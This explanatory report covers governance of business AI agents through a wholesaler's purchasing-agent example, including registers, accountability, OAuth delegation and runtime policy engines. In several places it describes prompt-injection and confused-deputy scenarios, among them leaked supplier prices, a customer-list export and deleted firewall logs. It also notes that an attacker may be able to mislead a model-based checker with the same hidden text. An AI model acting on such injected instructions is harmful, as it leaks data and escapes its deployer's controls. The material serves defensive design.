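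Regulators have so far fitted agents into these categories. The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, wrote *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) for controllers and processors that use agents. Its central distinction, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*, is that an agent may carry out the data handling, but the law attributes that handling to the organisation that deploys the agent and determines its purposes. In Britain, the ICO's *Tech futures* likewise says that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. It carries less weight because the ICO does not intend it as guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and international authorities to agentic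 AI* also lists publications by the EU's own data protection supervisor in November 2025 and by Turkey's authority in March 2026.

Outside services are harder to classify. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* says each service's role depends on how the agent uses it. A service that handles personal data to make the agent work will typically be a processor, as the wholesaler's software company probably is. If the agent consults a register held by another organisation, both organisations may be controllers. A service that supplies only non-personal data and cannot identify any user is not covered by data protection law. Iglesias, in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, adds that the controller must design and document these data flows, so a firm cannot leave the whole question to its supplier.

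### Blame without control

In *Moffatt* the company paid, and naming the operations director as agent owner does not transfer the wholesaler's legal liability to her. But her job and reputation are still at stake. Suppose the model developer releases an update overnight that makes the agent read boxes of 12 as single items, and the wholesaler receives twelve times the glassware it needs. She did not choose the update, may not have known about it and could not have predicted its effect. Blaming her would be unfair and would leave the cause in place.

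*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Managers often have only partial control over what they are accountable for, so the survey does not show that all of these officers face unfair blame. But it suggests that firms have assigned accountability for AI systems faster than authority over them.

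The person responsible for an agent must also have the authority and information to oversee it. For high-risk systems, Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers have authority and support as well as training. An operations director responsible for an agent, for example, must be able to pause it without asking anyone, see its logs, refuse new tools and receive the supplier's notices of changes. She also needs time for the job, because she will not read the logs of 40 agents on top of her normal work.

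Even an owner with all these powers cannot foresee everything a language model will do. It is fairer to judge her on whether she set sensible limits, acted on warnings and stopped the agent promptly than to hold her responsible for every output. If she asked for a spending limit and the managing director refused, he should answer for the result. She should also be able to decline the role in writing if the firm won't give her what it requires. Otherwise, everyone could avoid responsibility by pointing to someone else who had more control.

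### Does the model provider or the deployer have the final say?

Wang mainly discusses a dispute between companies over authority. On one view, which Wang calls frontier-provider sovereignty, the developers of the most capable models should have special authority because they know the models' abilities and failures best and can see dangerous capabilities first. Wang's clearest examples of this view are Anthropic's safety policy and the writing of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Wang instead thinks the deployer should have the final say over any consequential action, since it knows the circumstances and bears the consequences.

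The purchasing agent illustrates the case for holding the deployer responsible. The model developer may know how often its model misreads tables, but it does not know that the wholesaler's warehouse is full, that a supplier is in dispute with the firm or that orders above $5,000 need a director's signature. Wang also reviews public frameworks from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and finds that none gives model developers sole authority over what a business does with its agents, though the EU's leans furthest towards them.

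Wang's view faces two serious objections. First, deployers cannot detect some dangers, such as a model's growing ability to help with cyber attacks, so leaving everything to them would be reckless. Wang accepts this and would let providers decide whether to release a model and stop its use in an emergency. Second, deployers vary greatly in competence. Wang answers that providers can set minimum safeguards for everyone, while each deployer adds its own rules. That answer assumes deployers can use their authority, but few organisations in the EY survey had that much control over their agents.

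Wang's comparison should not carry too much weight. It scores the two views on six criteria that Wang chose, and the deployer view scores higher on five. Wang also uses the argument to promote Wang's own method for recording and approving agents' actions. The provider view, as Wang presents it, is mostly about testing models and blocking unsafe releases, so someone could hold it and still agree that a wholesaler should approve its own orders.

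The two kinds of authority can still conflict. If the model developer withdraws its model on a Friday because of a security flaw, the wholesaler has no working agent on Monday, even if it clearly has the right to approve orders. The purchasing manager then has to place orders by hand, so the operations director has to make sure he is still able to do so.

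## What should be written down before an agent goes live?

The operations director can answer for the purchasing agent only if she can look up what the firm allowed it to do. If a supplier phones about an order for 360 ovens, she needs to find out quickly whether the agent had permission to place it, who approved it, which stock figure it relied on and how to stop the next one. Nobody will remember all of this, and whoever set up the agent may have left the firm.

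Eight records would give her the answers. In a small firm, most of them could fit on a page.

| Record | What it is for | In the wholesaler's case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-use policy | Tells staff which uses the firm permits and who can approve a new agent | No agent may pay an invoice |
| Agent register | Lists every agent with its owner, purpose and permissions | One entry for the purchasing agent |
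| Risk assessment | Explains why the firm thought the task suitable, and which limits that judgement depends on | Orders need approval because a supplier may refuse to cancel |
| Approved tools and data | Fixes what the agent can reach, and which version of each source is current | Four tools, and this year's catalogues only |
| Test report | Shows what the firm tried, on which version of the agent, and what went wrong | The agent misread prices in two scanned catalogues |
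| Log specification | Lists the events that software must record, and for how long | Every order, with the stock figure behind it |
| Incident plan | Names who stops the agent, whom they tell and how work continues | The manager orders by hand |
| Risk acceptance | Names the person who accepted the remaining risk, and until when | The managing director, until March |

One of IMDA's case studies shows why the list of approved data should include versions. Cyber Sierra, a compliance company, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires. Early in development, the agent tended to give inaccurate answers because its document store held several versions of the same document, some expired. The team labelled each document with its version and expiry date so that software would select only current ones. The purchasing agent could make the same mistake if its data included last year's price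 list.

The log specification should start from the questions people will ask after a mistake. IMDA advises firms to decide first what their logs are for, to give priority to risky actions, and to make sure nobody can delete the trace of a failure. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for a record that connects source data to an action and its effects, with an entry for each handoff between agents. For the ovens, the record would list the stock record of 400, the figure of 40 that the agent read from it, the draft order for 360, the manager's approval and the email to the supplier. The operations director could then see that the error came when the agent read the stock record. The agent's written reasoning is a poor substitute because, as IMDA warns, it may not faithfully explain what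 the agent did.

Microsoft's *Governance and security for AI agents across the organization* advises against storing sensitive content in logs unnecessarily, so the wholesaler could log a reference to a confidential price list instead of a copy. Microsoft also wants firms to decide in advance how to disable an agent quickly, whom to tell and how to preserve the logs. The wholesaler's incident plan also needs suppliers' phone numbers, because stopping the agent does not cancel the orders it has already sent.

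The risk acceptance should describe a specific loss, because readers can't check a statement like "residual risk: low". For example, the managing director might sign a statement that a hidden instruction in a catalogue could make the agent email one supplier's prices to another, that the firm's filters reduce this risk without removing it, and that he accepts it until 1 March, when he must decide again. He is better placed to sign than the team that chose the agent because he can refuse to accept the risk.

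### A register entry for the purchasing agent

Microsoft recommends recording each agent's owner, purpose, platform and access, and accepts that a small organisation may be able to do this by hand. A spreadsheet would be enough for the wholesaler. Its entry for the purchasing agent could look like this, with invented names and dates:

| Field | Entry | Why the field is there |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | PUR-01, purchasing agent | The same code appears on its orders and in its logs |
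| Status | Live since 1 December 2026 | Staff can tell a live agent from a trial or a retired one |
| Owner | Ruth Hale, operations director | She answers for the agent and can stop it |
| Deputy | Sam Ortiz, IT manager | He covers her holidays |
| Purpose | Restock kitchen equipment from approved suppliers | Any other use needs new approval |
| Who instructs it | The purchasing manager | Nobody else may give it tasks |
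| Supplier and model | The software company's product, with the model's name and version | The owner can tell whether a notice of changes affects this agent |
| Tools | Search catalogues, check stock, place orders, send email | These set its action space |
| Data | Stock records, current catalogues, confidential price lists | A leak could expose any of these |
| Limits | The manager approves every order; a director also signs above $5,000 | Software and reviewers need the same figures |
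| Barred | Paying invoices, changing suppliers' bank details | Nobody should add these later by accident |
| Connected agents | None | A change to a connected agent could affect this one |
| Last test | 24 November 2026, with two open faults | The result applies only to the version tested |
| Logs | Orders, emails and tool calls, kept for one year | An investigator knows where to look |
| How to stop it | Disable the PUR-01 account, then phone Sam Ortiz | Anyone on duty can follow it |
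| Remaining risk | Accepted by the managing director until 1 March 2027 | Someone has to decide again |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or after a major change | The entry will otherwise go out of date |

The "barred" field lists paying invoices and changing bank details, even though the agent has no tool for either, so that whoever adds tools next year will know the firm left those tools out on purpose.

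### Agent sprawl

A register is worth keeping even when a firm has only one agent, because others may follow. The sales team may add one to answer enquiries, the finance staff may switch on one that came with their accounting package, and an employee may build another to sort her email. IMDA calls it agent sprawl when agents multiply without central management. A firm can lose track of where its agents came from, and older agents may not work properly with newer ones. Stability Solutions, another of IMDA's case studies, runs 26 agents around the clock across almost all of its functions. That isn't sprawl if somebody tracks them, but tracking them requires a written register because nobody could remember 26 sets of permissions.

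IMDA wants a central system to issue and track every agent's identity and permissions, to prevent sprawl. The wholesaler's IT manager could refuse to create an account for an agent until it is in the register. This would miss agents that run under an employee's own login or come built into other software, so he should also compare the register with the firm's software bills and access logs. With a complete register, he could spot two agents doing the same job, or one whose owner has left.

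Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes how the company's IT department manages agents that employees build. The department deletes an employee's personal agents when that person leaves. It ties the lifespan of a team's agent to attestation, in which people confirm that they are accountable for it.

The amount of review depends on what an agent can do and who can use it. Simple agents that only retrieve information need no review, because they can access only what their creators can. A custom agent needs security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI reviews before it enters the company-wide catalogue. Microsoft registers professionally built agents in a central system and expects them to comply with its policies within 14 days. It finds that agents tend to fall out of compliance later, when it introduces new policies, measures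 or deadlines, so a record can go out of date even if the agent hasn't changed.

Microsoft also uses this account to promote Agent 365, its product for managing agents. It doesn't report how many agents it has, how many it has deleted or how often it finds unregistered ones, so readers can't judge how well the system works. The wholesaler could still copy the rule about leavers, but the IT manager should check who uses a leaver's "personal" agent before deleting it, because a whole team may have come to depend on it.

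### What developers disclose

The wholesaler can fill in most of the register itself, but its risk assessment and test report depend partly on what the software company will tell it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents, using public sources and correspondence with developers, with a cut-off of 31 December 2025.

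Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps were much worse for safety, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty. For the 13 enterprise agents, the products closest to what the wholesaler bought, the share was 66%. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23.

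Only four agents had a system card, a document about risks and evaluations, that covered the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model is no substitute, because critical behaviour also comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies, as Staufer points out in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. For example, the wholesaler could not learn from the model's card how often its agent orders the same fridge twice.

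HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build agents, shows the difficulty for a buyer. According to Staufer and colleagues, Breeze underwent penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. Customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way they will use the platform. An incident plan also needs to include a way to stop the agent, but the researchers found no documented way to stop four agents, including Breeze.

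A developer may have run tests without publishing them. Only 23% of the companies replied to the researchers, and a developer may show a paying customer what it won't publish. The index also leaves out specialised agents, so the wholesaler's product could be better or worse documented than the agents it covers. The wholesaler should ask the software company for the missing information and record the answer. If the company refuses, the wholesaler should write "not disclosed" rather than leave a blank, so that readers know someone asked. It should also describe what it did instead, such as running its own test on 50 real catalogues.

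### Rules that software can read

Software can't act on limits written as prose in a risk assessment, so someone has to turn them into settings. The document and the settings can then stop matching. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes writing the rules once, in a file that both people and software can read.

A Policy Card has ten sections. Each rule in the main section specifies an actor, an action, the thing it affects, a condition, and whether to allow the action, deny it or require escalation. Any exception needs an approver, a reason and a time limit. Other sections set out the evidence to log, the failures that trigger an immediate review, and duties that always apply, such as recording a customer's consent.

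One of Mavračić's examples is a card for a bank's payments agent. The agent may pay up to 2,000 to a payee it has paid before if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.7 and a few other checks are clear. It must escalate a first payment of 1,000 or more to a new payee and refuse any payment with a sanctions match. The bank keeps the evidence for 90 days. The wholesaler's card could allow the agent to draft orders, require it to escalate before placing one, and deny any order to an unapproved supplier. The evidence would include the stock figure, its source and the manager's approval.

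A program called a validator checks each card, and a firm can set it to block a launch if the card fails. The checks are mostly of form, such as whether sections are missing or the firm would delete logs before the next review. The three rules printed for the payments agent don't cover every payment. A payment of 5,000 to a familiar payee, with every risk check clear, is too large for the "allow" rule but meets no condition for escalation or refusal. The full card may cover this case, but none of the checks Mavračić lists would catch such a gap. The wholesaler should add a final rule that refuses anything the other rules don't cover.

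The paper shows that one format can hold rules for banking, medical triage and military planning, and that the example cards pass the validator. It reports no measurements from running agents, and it does not show whether agents with cards break fewer rules or whether ordinary staff can write a card correctly. Mavračić also leaves the translation of cards into existing rule-enforcement languages to future work.

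Another problem with relying on an agent to read and enforce its own card is that a prompt injection could make the model ignore the card as well as the manager's instructions. Separate software would have to apply the card's rules before an action takes effect.

### Which changes reopen approval?

The file describes the agent as the firm approved it, but agents change often. IMDA suggests deciding in advance what triggers a review: a technical change such as a new model or tool, a change in the business, a drop in performance or a new legal requirement. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt. New models and changes in autonomy may need a full review, and changes that affect high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment.

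| What changes | Example | What the wholesaler does first |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The software company moves to a newer version | Repeats the tests; the owner approves again |
| Prompt, style only | Emails to suppliers become shorter | A second person reads the change and runs a short test |
| Prompt, affecting a limit | "Only approved suppliers" becomes "preferably approved suppliers" | Treats it as a change of permission |
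| Tool | The agent can now cancel orders | Scores the tasks again, tests the tool and asks security |
| Permission | Orders under $500 no longer need approval | Writes a new risk assessment and gets a new signature |

The firm should sort changes by their possible effect, not their size. Replacing "only" with "preferably" is a tiny edit, but it removes a limit on where the firm's money goes. In an emergency, the owner should be able to reduce the agent's power at once, for example by removing a tool, and fill in the paperwork afterwards.

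Small changes matter more when agents pass work to each other. Suppose the wholesaler adds a forecasting agent that sends sales estimates to the purchasing agent. Somebody edits the forecasting agent's prompt to shorten its reports, and it stops marking early estimates as provisional. The purchasing agent then treats those estimates as final when it drafts orders. Each agent might still pass its own tests, and the purchasing agent's owner would have no reason to look for a problem, since nobody had changed her agent. The "connected agents" field shows whoever edits the forecasting agent whom to warn, so the two owners can test the whole workflow again.

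### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires in writing

A firm can compare its records with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to run part of its work. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. The identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), defines "documented information" to cover both instructions and records of results in any format, so a spreadsheet can count.

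Advisera's *List of ISO 42001 mandatory documents* goes through the requirements clause by clause. A firm must document:

- the scope of its management system, its AI policy and its objectives
- how it assesses and treats risks, and the results
- its assessments of how its AI systems affect people and society
- evidence that its staff are competent
- the results of monitoring, internal audits and management reviews
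- what it did when it failed to meet a requirement

An annex adds 38 controls, including a policy for using AI, a list of the data, tools, computing and people involved, a deployment plan, event logs and a plan for telling users about incidents. A firm must document each control unless it marks that control as not applicable in its Statement of Applicability. The wholesaler doesn't build AI, so it could probably exclude several controls on design and development.

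Advisera, a compliance consultancy, counts more than 20 required documents, although one document can cover several controls. The wholesaler's eight records would meet only some of these requirements. They lack an audit programme and a management review, for example. But the standard dates from 2023 and covers AI of every kind. Advisera's list does not specifically mention spending limits, connected agents or a way to stop an agent, so a firm could produce every document on it and still be unsure what its agent is allowed to buy.

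### Will anybody read the file?

Critics of this kind of documentation expect that nobody will read it. A team might fill in the forms to get its launch approved, then give the agent a new model and two more tools within six months without updating them. An outdated file can be worse than none if a manager relies on it. Writing the documentation also takes time that staff could spend testing the agent or reducing its access. Neither IMDA nor Microsoft offers figures showing that firms with fuller records have fewer failures.

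The most convincing reply is to refuse to run an agent whose record is incomplete. The wholesaler's IT manager could set up the agent's account to work only while the register lists a current owner, a test report for the version in use and a risk acceptance that hasn't expired. Mavračić's validator does something similar at launch. Microsoft's 14-day allowance seems too lenient for an agent that can place orders on its first day.

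Blocking incomplete records makes people fill in the fields, but not necessarily truthfully. A hurried team can type "N/A" in every box. Errors are easier to notice if other software uses the entries. For example, if the ordering system takes its spending limit from the register, a limit that is too low will soon block a legitimate order and somebody will complain. Nobody will complain that way about a limit that is too high, so an auditor still has to check. The auditor can also phone the deputy, ask for the history of one order, or try the stop procedure at a quiet time.

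A strict rule may also keep some agents off the register, because staff who find the official route too slow can run them under their own logins. The firm should therefore ask for a few lines about an agent that summarises meetings, and require the full file only for agents that can spend money, change records or contact outsiders.

An agent that stops when its record expires could leave the warehouse short of stock, so the owner should get a warning two weeks before the expiry date. If she hasn't renewed the record by that date, the agent should stop, and the purchasing manager should place the orders himself.

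## How are an agent's identity, permissions and limits enforced?

The register records that the purchasing agent may not pay invoices, but it is only a spreadsheet, so the wholesaler's other systems have to enforce that limit. They must identify the agent, check what it is allowed to do and refuse everything else.

### Why an agent needs its own identity

The quickest way to connect the agent would be to give it the purchasing manager's password. The agent could then reach everything he can, including things it doesn't need, such as his team's appraisals. The firm could not lock the agent out without locking him out too, and every log would record its actions under his name. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a security blog post, describes an agent that follows a hidden instruction on a web page and exports a customer list at 2 a.m. using an employee's access. The security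 logs record this as a permitted export by the employee.

Agents already commonly use people's logins, according to *Back to the Future*, NIST's August post on agents and identity. The post argues that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Otherwise a firm loses non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they cannot later deny it. If a supplier disputes an order, the wholesaler may need to show whether the manager or the agent sent it. The same problem arises when an employee installs an agent on a laptop, because the agent usually runs under the employee's account. NIST suggests running such an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what it can access.

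The agent also needs a safe credential. Many firms use an API key, which works like a long password for software and may stay valid for years. Anyone who finds the key can use it, and NIST warns that people often leave keys in configuration files and logs. A credential that expires after 15 minutes gives a thief much less time to use it.

ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents, deny access to any agent or key not in it, and regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. The wholesaler's agent register can serve as this registry.

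An identity proves which agent sent a request, but not whose instructions the agent is following, so PUR-01 would still log in as usual after a successful prompt injection.

### Passing authority from a person to an agent

When the manager asks the agent to restock ovens, he delegates some of his authority to it. The usual standard for this is OAuth, which gives software limited access to an account without handing over the password. The software receives a token, a piece of data that it presents with each request. A 2020 extension, RFC 8693, lets a token carry two identities. As Darinor explains, the "sub" field identifies the person who delegated the task and the "act" field identifies the software acting for them. The ordering system can then record that PUR-01 placed an order on behalf of the purchasing manager.

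Suppose PUR-01 starts a sub-agent to check how many ovens are in stock. The credentials could look like this, with invented expiry times:

| Credential | What it carries | When it expires | How the firm cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's login | His name and role | At the end of the day | IT disables his account |
| PUR-01's certificate | The agent's code, and a key that only this agent holds | After one day, unless renewed | IT removes PUR-01 from the registry |
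| PUR-01's token | The manager as "sub" and PUR-01 as "act"; permission to place orders in the ordering system | After 15 minutes | The login server cancels it |
| The sub-agent's token | The manager as "sub" and the sub-agent as "act", with PUR-01 recorded behind it; permission to read oven stock | After 5 minutes | The login server cancels it |

Each handoff passes on less authority. The sub-agent cannot place an order, even if a hidden instruction tells it to, because the ordering system will not accept its token. The agencies add that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and that every delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

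Cancelling a token does not always take effect immediately. Some systems check the token with the login server on every request, so a cancellation takes effect at once. Others check only the server's digital signature on the token, which is faster, but they will accept a cancelled token until it expires. RFC 8693 does not require that cancelling PUR-01's token also cancels the sub-agent's token, so whether it does depends on the product. The IT manager can test this by cancelling PUR-01's token and checking whether the sub-agent can still read the stock records.

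Recording both identities also helps prevent "confused deputy" attacks, in which someone tricks a trusted program into using access they do not have themselves. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has broad write access to company devices. A malicious employee outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. The agent has permission to delete them, but the employee does not. A system that required both to have permission would block the deletion.

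### What OAuth handles badly

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. NIST recommends an extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a secret key, so a thief would need both.

OAuth's permissions, called scopes, are often too broad for agents. A typical scope might let software create orders, but could not limit it to orders below $5,000 from approved suppliers. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry such limits. The ordering system still has to understand and apply them, and an older system may not.

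Permissions are harder to enforce across long chains of agents. WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that NIST treats delegation from one agent to a second and then a third as an open question. A token under RFC 8693 can list every earlier agent in the chain, but under the standard, the receiving system should consider only the person and the current agent when it decides on access. The ordering system could therefore have a record that a suspect agent handled the request and still approve it. NIST mentions a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry context along the chain and ensure that authority shrinks along the way.

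A token also reflects a decision made before the agent started work, and it does not change when the agent later reads something confidential. The OpenID Foundation's *How we got here* describes work by Phil Windley, who argues that short-lived credentials may not be enough and that systems may have to consider an agent's whole intended path.

None of this is settled. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, asked how firms might identify agents and which standards need adapting. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In October, NIST added a post on designing identity systems, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and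 Authorization* (NCCoE), still invites comments. Several groups also discussed the subject at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. Much of that discussion concerned problems the internet standards community has faced for decades, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026).

Current standards cover delegation from a manager to one agent fairly well, so the wholesaler can avoid long chains of sub-agents and use these standards without waiting for the answers.

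### How a minor tool gains an agent's powers

In the procurement scenario the six agencies describe, an attacker takes over a minor tool and ends up approving payments. At each step, a different control could have stopped the attacker.

| What happens | Control that would stop it |
|---|---|
| The organisation gives the agent broad access to avoid delays | Least privilege: the agent can propose a payment or a contract change but cannot approve either |
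| It reviews the permissions only at launch | Permissions that expire, and a new check on every request |
| Other agents start to trust whatever the procurement agent sends | Each receiving agent checks the sender's identity and its authority for that request |
| An attacker takes over a minor tool | A list of approved tools and versions, which staff verify regularly |
| The tool gains the agent's access | A separate credential for the tool, which works only for the tool's own job |
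| The attacker's requests make the agent alter contracts and approve payments | A check on who made the original request, and a different identity for approvals |
| The logs look normal | Logs that include the tool and the original request, and that the agent cannot edit |

Least privilege matters most here, because an attacker can use a tool in two ways. If the tool runs with the agent's credentials, the attacker can use them, which giving the tool a separate credential would prevent. The attacker can also put instructions in the text that the tool returns to the agent's model, and the agent may then make the harmful request itself, with its own valid credentials. Restricting the tool's credential would not help in that case, but restricting the agent's permissions would, since an agent without permission to approve payments could not approve one.

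The list of approved tools also doesn't protect against an attacker who compromises a version that staff have already verified, because the tool stays on the list until somebody checks it again.

Checking permissions on every request is important because the reason for an earlier decision may no longer apply. The agencies describe a customer support agent that keeps relying on stored permission decisions after an attacker takes over its scheduling component. The attacker uses that component to reach account-management functions, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

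In the procurement scenario, narrow permissions cause delays, which is a plausible reason why firms grant too much access. The wholesaler can reduce them by starting PUR-01 with very few permissions and reviewing its refused requests each week. Sam Ortiz, the IT manager, can add permission to open the current catalogue if PUR-01 is regularly refused it, but he should find out why if the agent tries to open the payroll.

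### Instructions in a prompt and limits in the system

The wholesaler could enforce its $5,000 limit by writing "never place an order above $5,000 without a director's signature" in the agent's instructions, or by setting the ordering system to reject such orders. As *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains, the instruction makes a forbidden order less likely, but nothing in the prompt can prevent the order if the agent tries to place it anyway. The ordering system's limit works even if the model misreads its instructions or follows someone else's.

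The instruction is still worth including, because an agent that does not know about the limit may submit the same large order repeatedly or split it into two smaller ones. Prompts also suit preferences that have no exact boundary, such as choosing an earlier delivery when prices are similar.

Some products put the limits in the agent's own code. Kaptein and colleagues consider such limits useful but weak, because an agent that can write and run code could in principle get around them. The firm also cannot update or audit these limits separately from the agent. A limit in the ordering system avoids both problems.

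Fixed software is poor at enforcing rules that depend on meaning. Suppose the agent writes to a supplier, "Another firm has offered us the same oven for a little under four hundred." A filter that searches for "$395" would miss this, but a second language model might detect that the email reveals a competitor's offer, so a model-based check is useful for free text. The agencies likewise recommend a second agent that compares new tasks with the organisation's policy before those tasks run.

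The second model can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to mislead it with the same hidden text. It should therefore receive only the draft email and the rule, have no tools, and return either "allow" or "refuse". The wholesaler should let it add refusals but never lift a fixed limit. Kaptein and colleagues would record the model's answer as a step in the agent's history and use a fixed rule to decide what happens next. An auditor can then repeat the fixed part of the decision and get the same result.

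### Why permissions cannot express rules about sequences

The purchasing agent's job includes reading one supplier's confidential prices and emailing another supplier, but an agent that does both can leak a price. The wholesaler wants to forbid the email only after the agent has read the prices, and no list of permissions can express this rule.

Kaptein and colleagues call the sequence of steps an agent has taken on a task its path. A step can be a call to a language model, a call to a tool or a handoff to another agent, and the path records what went into each step and what came out. They define a rule as a function that software calculates before the agent's next action:

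π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

| Symbol | Meaning | For the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's identity and registered details | PUR-01, its owner, purpose and tools |
| P | The path so far | It checked the stock and opened a price list |
| s | The proposed action and its input | Send this email to this supplier |
| Σ | Shared facts about all the firm's agents | Another agent has already opened the same list |

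The function returns the probability that the action would break the rule, from 0 (certainly wouldn't) to 1 (certainly would). It has to be deterministic, so the same four inputs always give the same result.

An ordinary permission is a simple rule of this kind that uses only A and the type of action in s. If PUR-01 may send email, the result is 0, and otherwise it is 1. PUR-01 might want to send the same email to the same supplier after only checking the stock, or after reading a competitor's confidential prices. The wholesaler's rule should give 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but a permission must give the same result in both because the agent and the action are identical. The software needs the path to tell the two cases apart.

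The software that applies the rules, which Kaptein and colleagues call a policy engine, works in two phases. At registration, it checks things that depend only on the agent, such as whether it has an owner and a stated purpose, and whether it has changed. To detect changes, it calculates a hash, a short code derived from the agent's definition, and compares it with the hash of the approved version. If somebody has edited a prompt or added a tool, the hashes will differ and the agent cannot start until the firm registers it again. The wholesaler could use this to enforce its rule that changes reopen approval, although the hash would stay the same if the supplier ran a new model under the old name.

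The engine checks each proposed action before it takes effect. It can keep a short summary of the path so far, such as the most sensitive data the agent has opened and whether a person has approved the task. Updating this summary after each step saves the engine from rereading the whole path every time.

The engine then combines the results of all the rules into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

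The score is the probability that the action breaks at least one rule. If the probability is 0.2 for each of three rules, the score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.49. The engine lets the action through if the score is low and blocks it if the score is high. In between, it can pause the agent, give it a hint about the rule or refer the decision to a person. The formula is correct only if the rules are independent. If all three depend on the same price list, the true probability could be close to 0.2, and the engine would intervene too often.

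For a firm with many agents, Kaptein and colleagues aim to get as much useful work as possible from the agents while keeping the expected number of rule-breaking tasks below a fixed limit. If the limit were the only goal, an engine could meet it by blocking everything. They measure each task by its score at the last step, which could hide an earlier problem. If the engine lets through a doubtful email and the agent finishes by checking the stock, the last score may be 0. The wholesaler should also record each task's highest score.

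These checks also produce the logs. For each step, the engine can store the path, the shared facts, the proposed action, the score, the decision and the version of the rules in force. If a supplier complains about a leaked price, Ruth Hale, the operations director, can see which rule allowed the email. With logs alone, the firm can detect a violation only after it happens, so they are a fallback for agents whose actions it cannot intercept.

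### The purchasing agent and the confidential prices

Suppose the wholesaler buys ovens from two suppliers, Alder and Birch. Its rule is to refuse any message to a supplier if the agent has opened another supplier's confidential prices. The engine keeps a list of the suppliers whose prices the agent has opened during the task.

| Proposed action | Prices opened so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Email Birch to ask for a delivery date | None | Allow |
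| Open Alder's confidential prices | None | Allow, and add Alder to the list |
| Email Alder to confirm an order | Alder | Allow, since Alder knows its own prices |
| Email Birch to ask for a delivery date | Alder | Refuse |

The agent emails Birch the same question twice, and the engine blocks only the second email, even though it may be harmless. The rule depends on what the agent has read, not on what the email contains. This makes the rule hard to bypass, but it also blocks some harmless emails.

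False blocks could be very frequent here, because the agent's job is to compare prices, and once it has opened both suppliers' lists, the rule forbids it to email either of them. The wholesaler could instead divide the work between two agents. The first reads the price lists and chooses a supplier, but cannot contact anyone outside the firm. The second writes the emails and cannot open the price lists. The agencies recommend a similar separation between agents that read and agents that act, with strict controls on what passes between them. The first agent should pass on only fixed fields, such as the product, quantity and chosen supplier, because free text could include a price.

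The rule must cover every channel the agent can use to send data outside the firm. An agent that cannot email Birch might still type Alder's price into the comment box on Birch's ordering site. The rule must also cover memory, because the list of opened prices will be empty when the agent starts a new task, even if it saved Alder's price during the last one. The software should label the saved note as Alder's confidential data and add Alder to the list whenever the agent reads the note.

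If another agent reads the price and passes on a summary, PUR-01's own path will not show where the information came from. Kaptein and colleagues therefore include shared facts in the definition. They suggest that a sub-agent should report at least the most sensitive data it opened and any barriers this activated, but exactly what it should report remains an open problem.

### Duties, exceptions and conflicts between rules

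A refusal is not always enough. The wholesaler may want to allow an action on condition that something else follows. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, add this to runtime rules. Deontic logic is the logic of what one may, must and must not do. Their system has four kinds of rule, shown here with examples from the wholesaler:

| Kind of rule | Example |
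|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may place an approved order |
| Prohibition | The agent may not order from an unapproved supplier |
| Duty | After an order above $5,000, the agent must notify the finance staff within an hour |
| Waiver | The agent need not notify them if the order repeats one they already expect |

The system refuses anything that no rule permits. When it permits an action with a duty attached, it records the duty and a deadline, and alerts somebody if the agent misses the deadline. It cannot make the agent carry out the duty. For something as simple as a notification, the wholesaler should have the ordering system send the message, so that it doesn't depend on the agent.

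Rules can also conflict. In one of the paper's examples, an organisation prohibits all exports of regulated data, but a project needs to export some. Under the policy, an agent may export the data only if it presents an approval from a named compliance authority, and this permission overrides the ban. Joshi and colleagues argue that this approach is easier to audit than systems where the result depends on the order of the rules.

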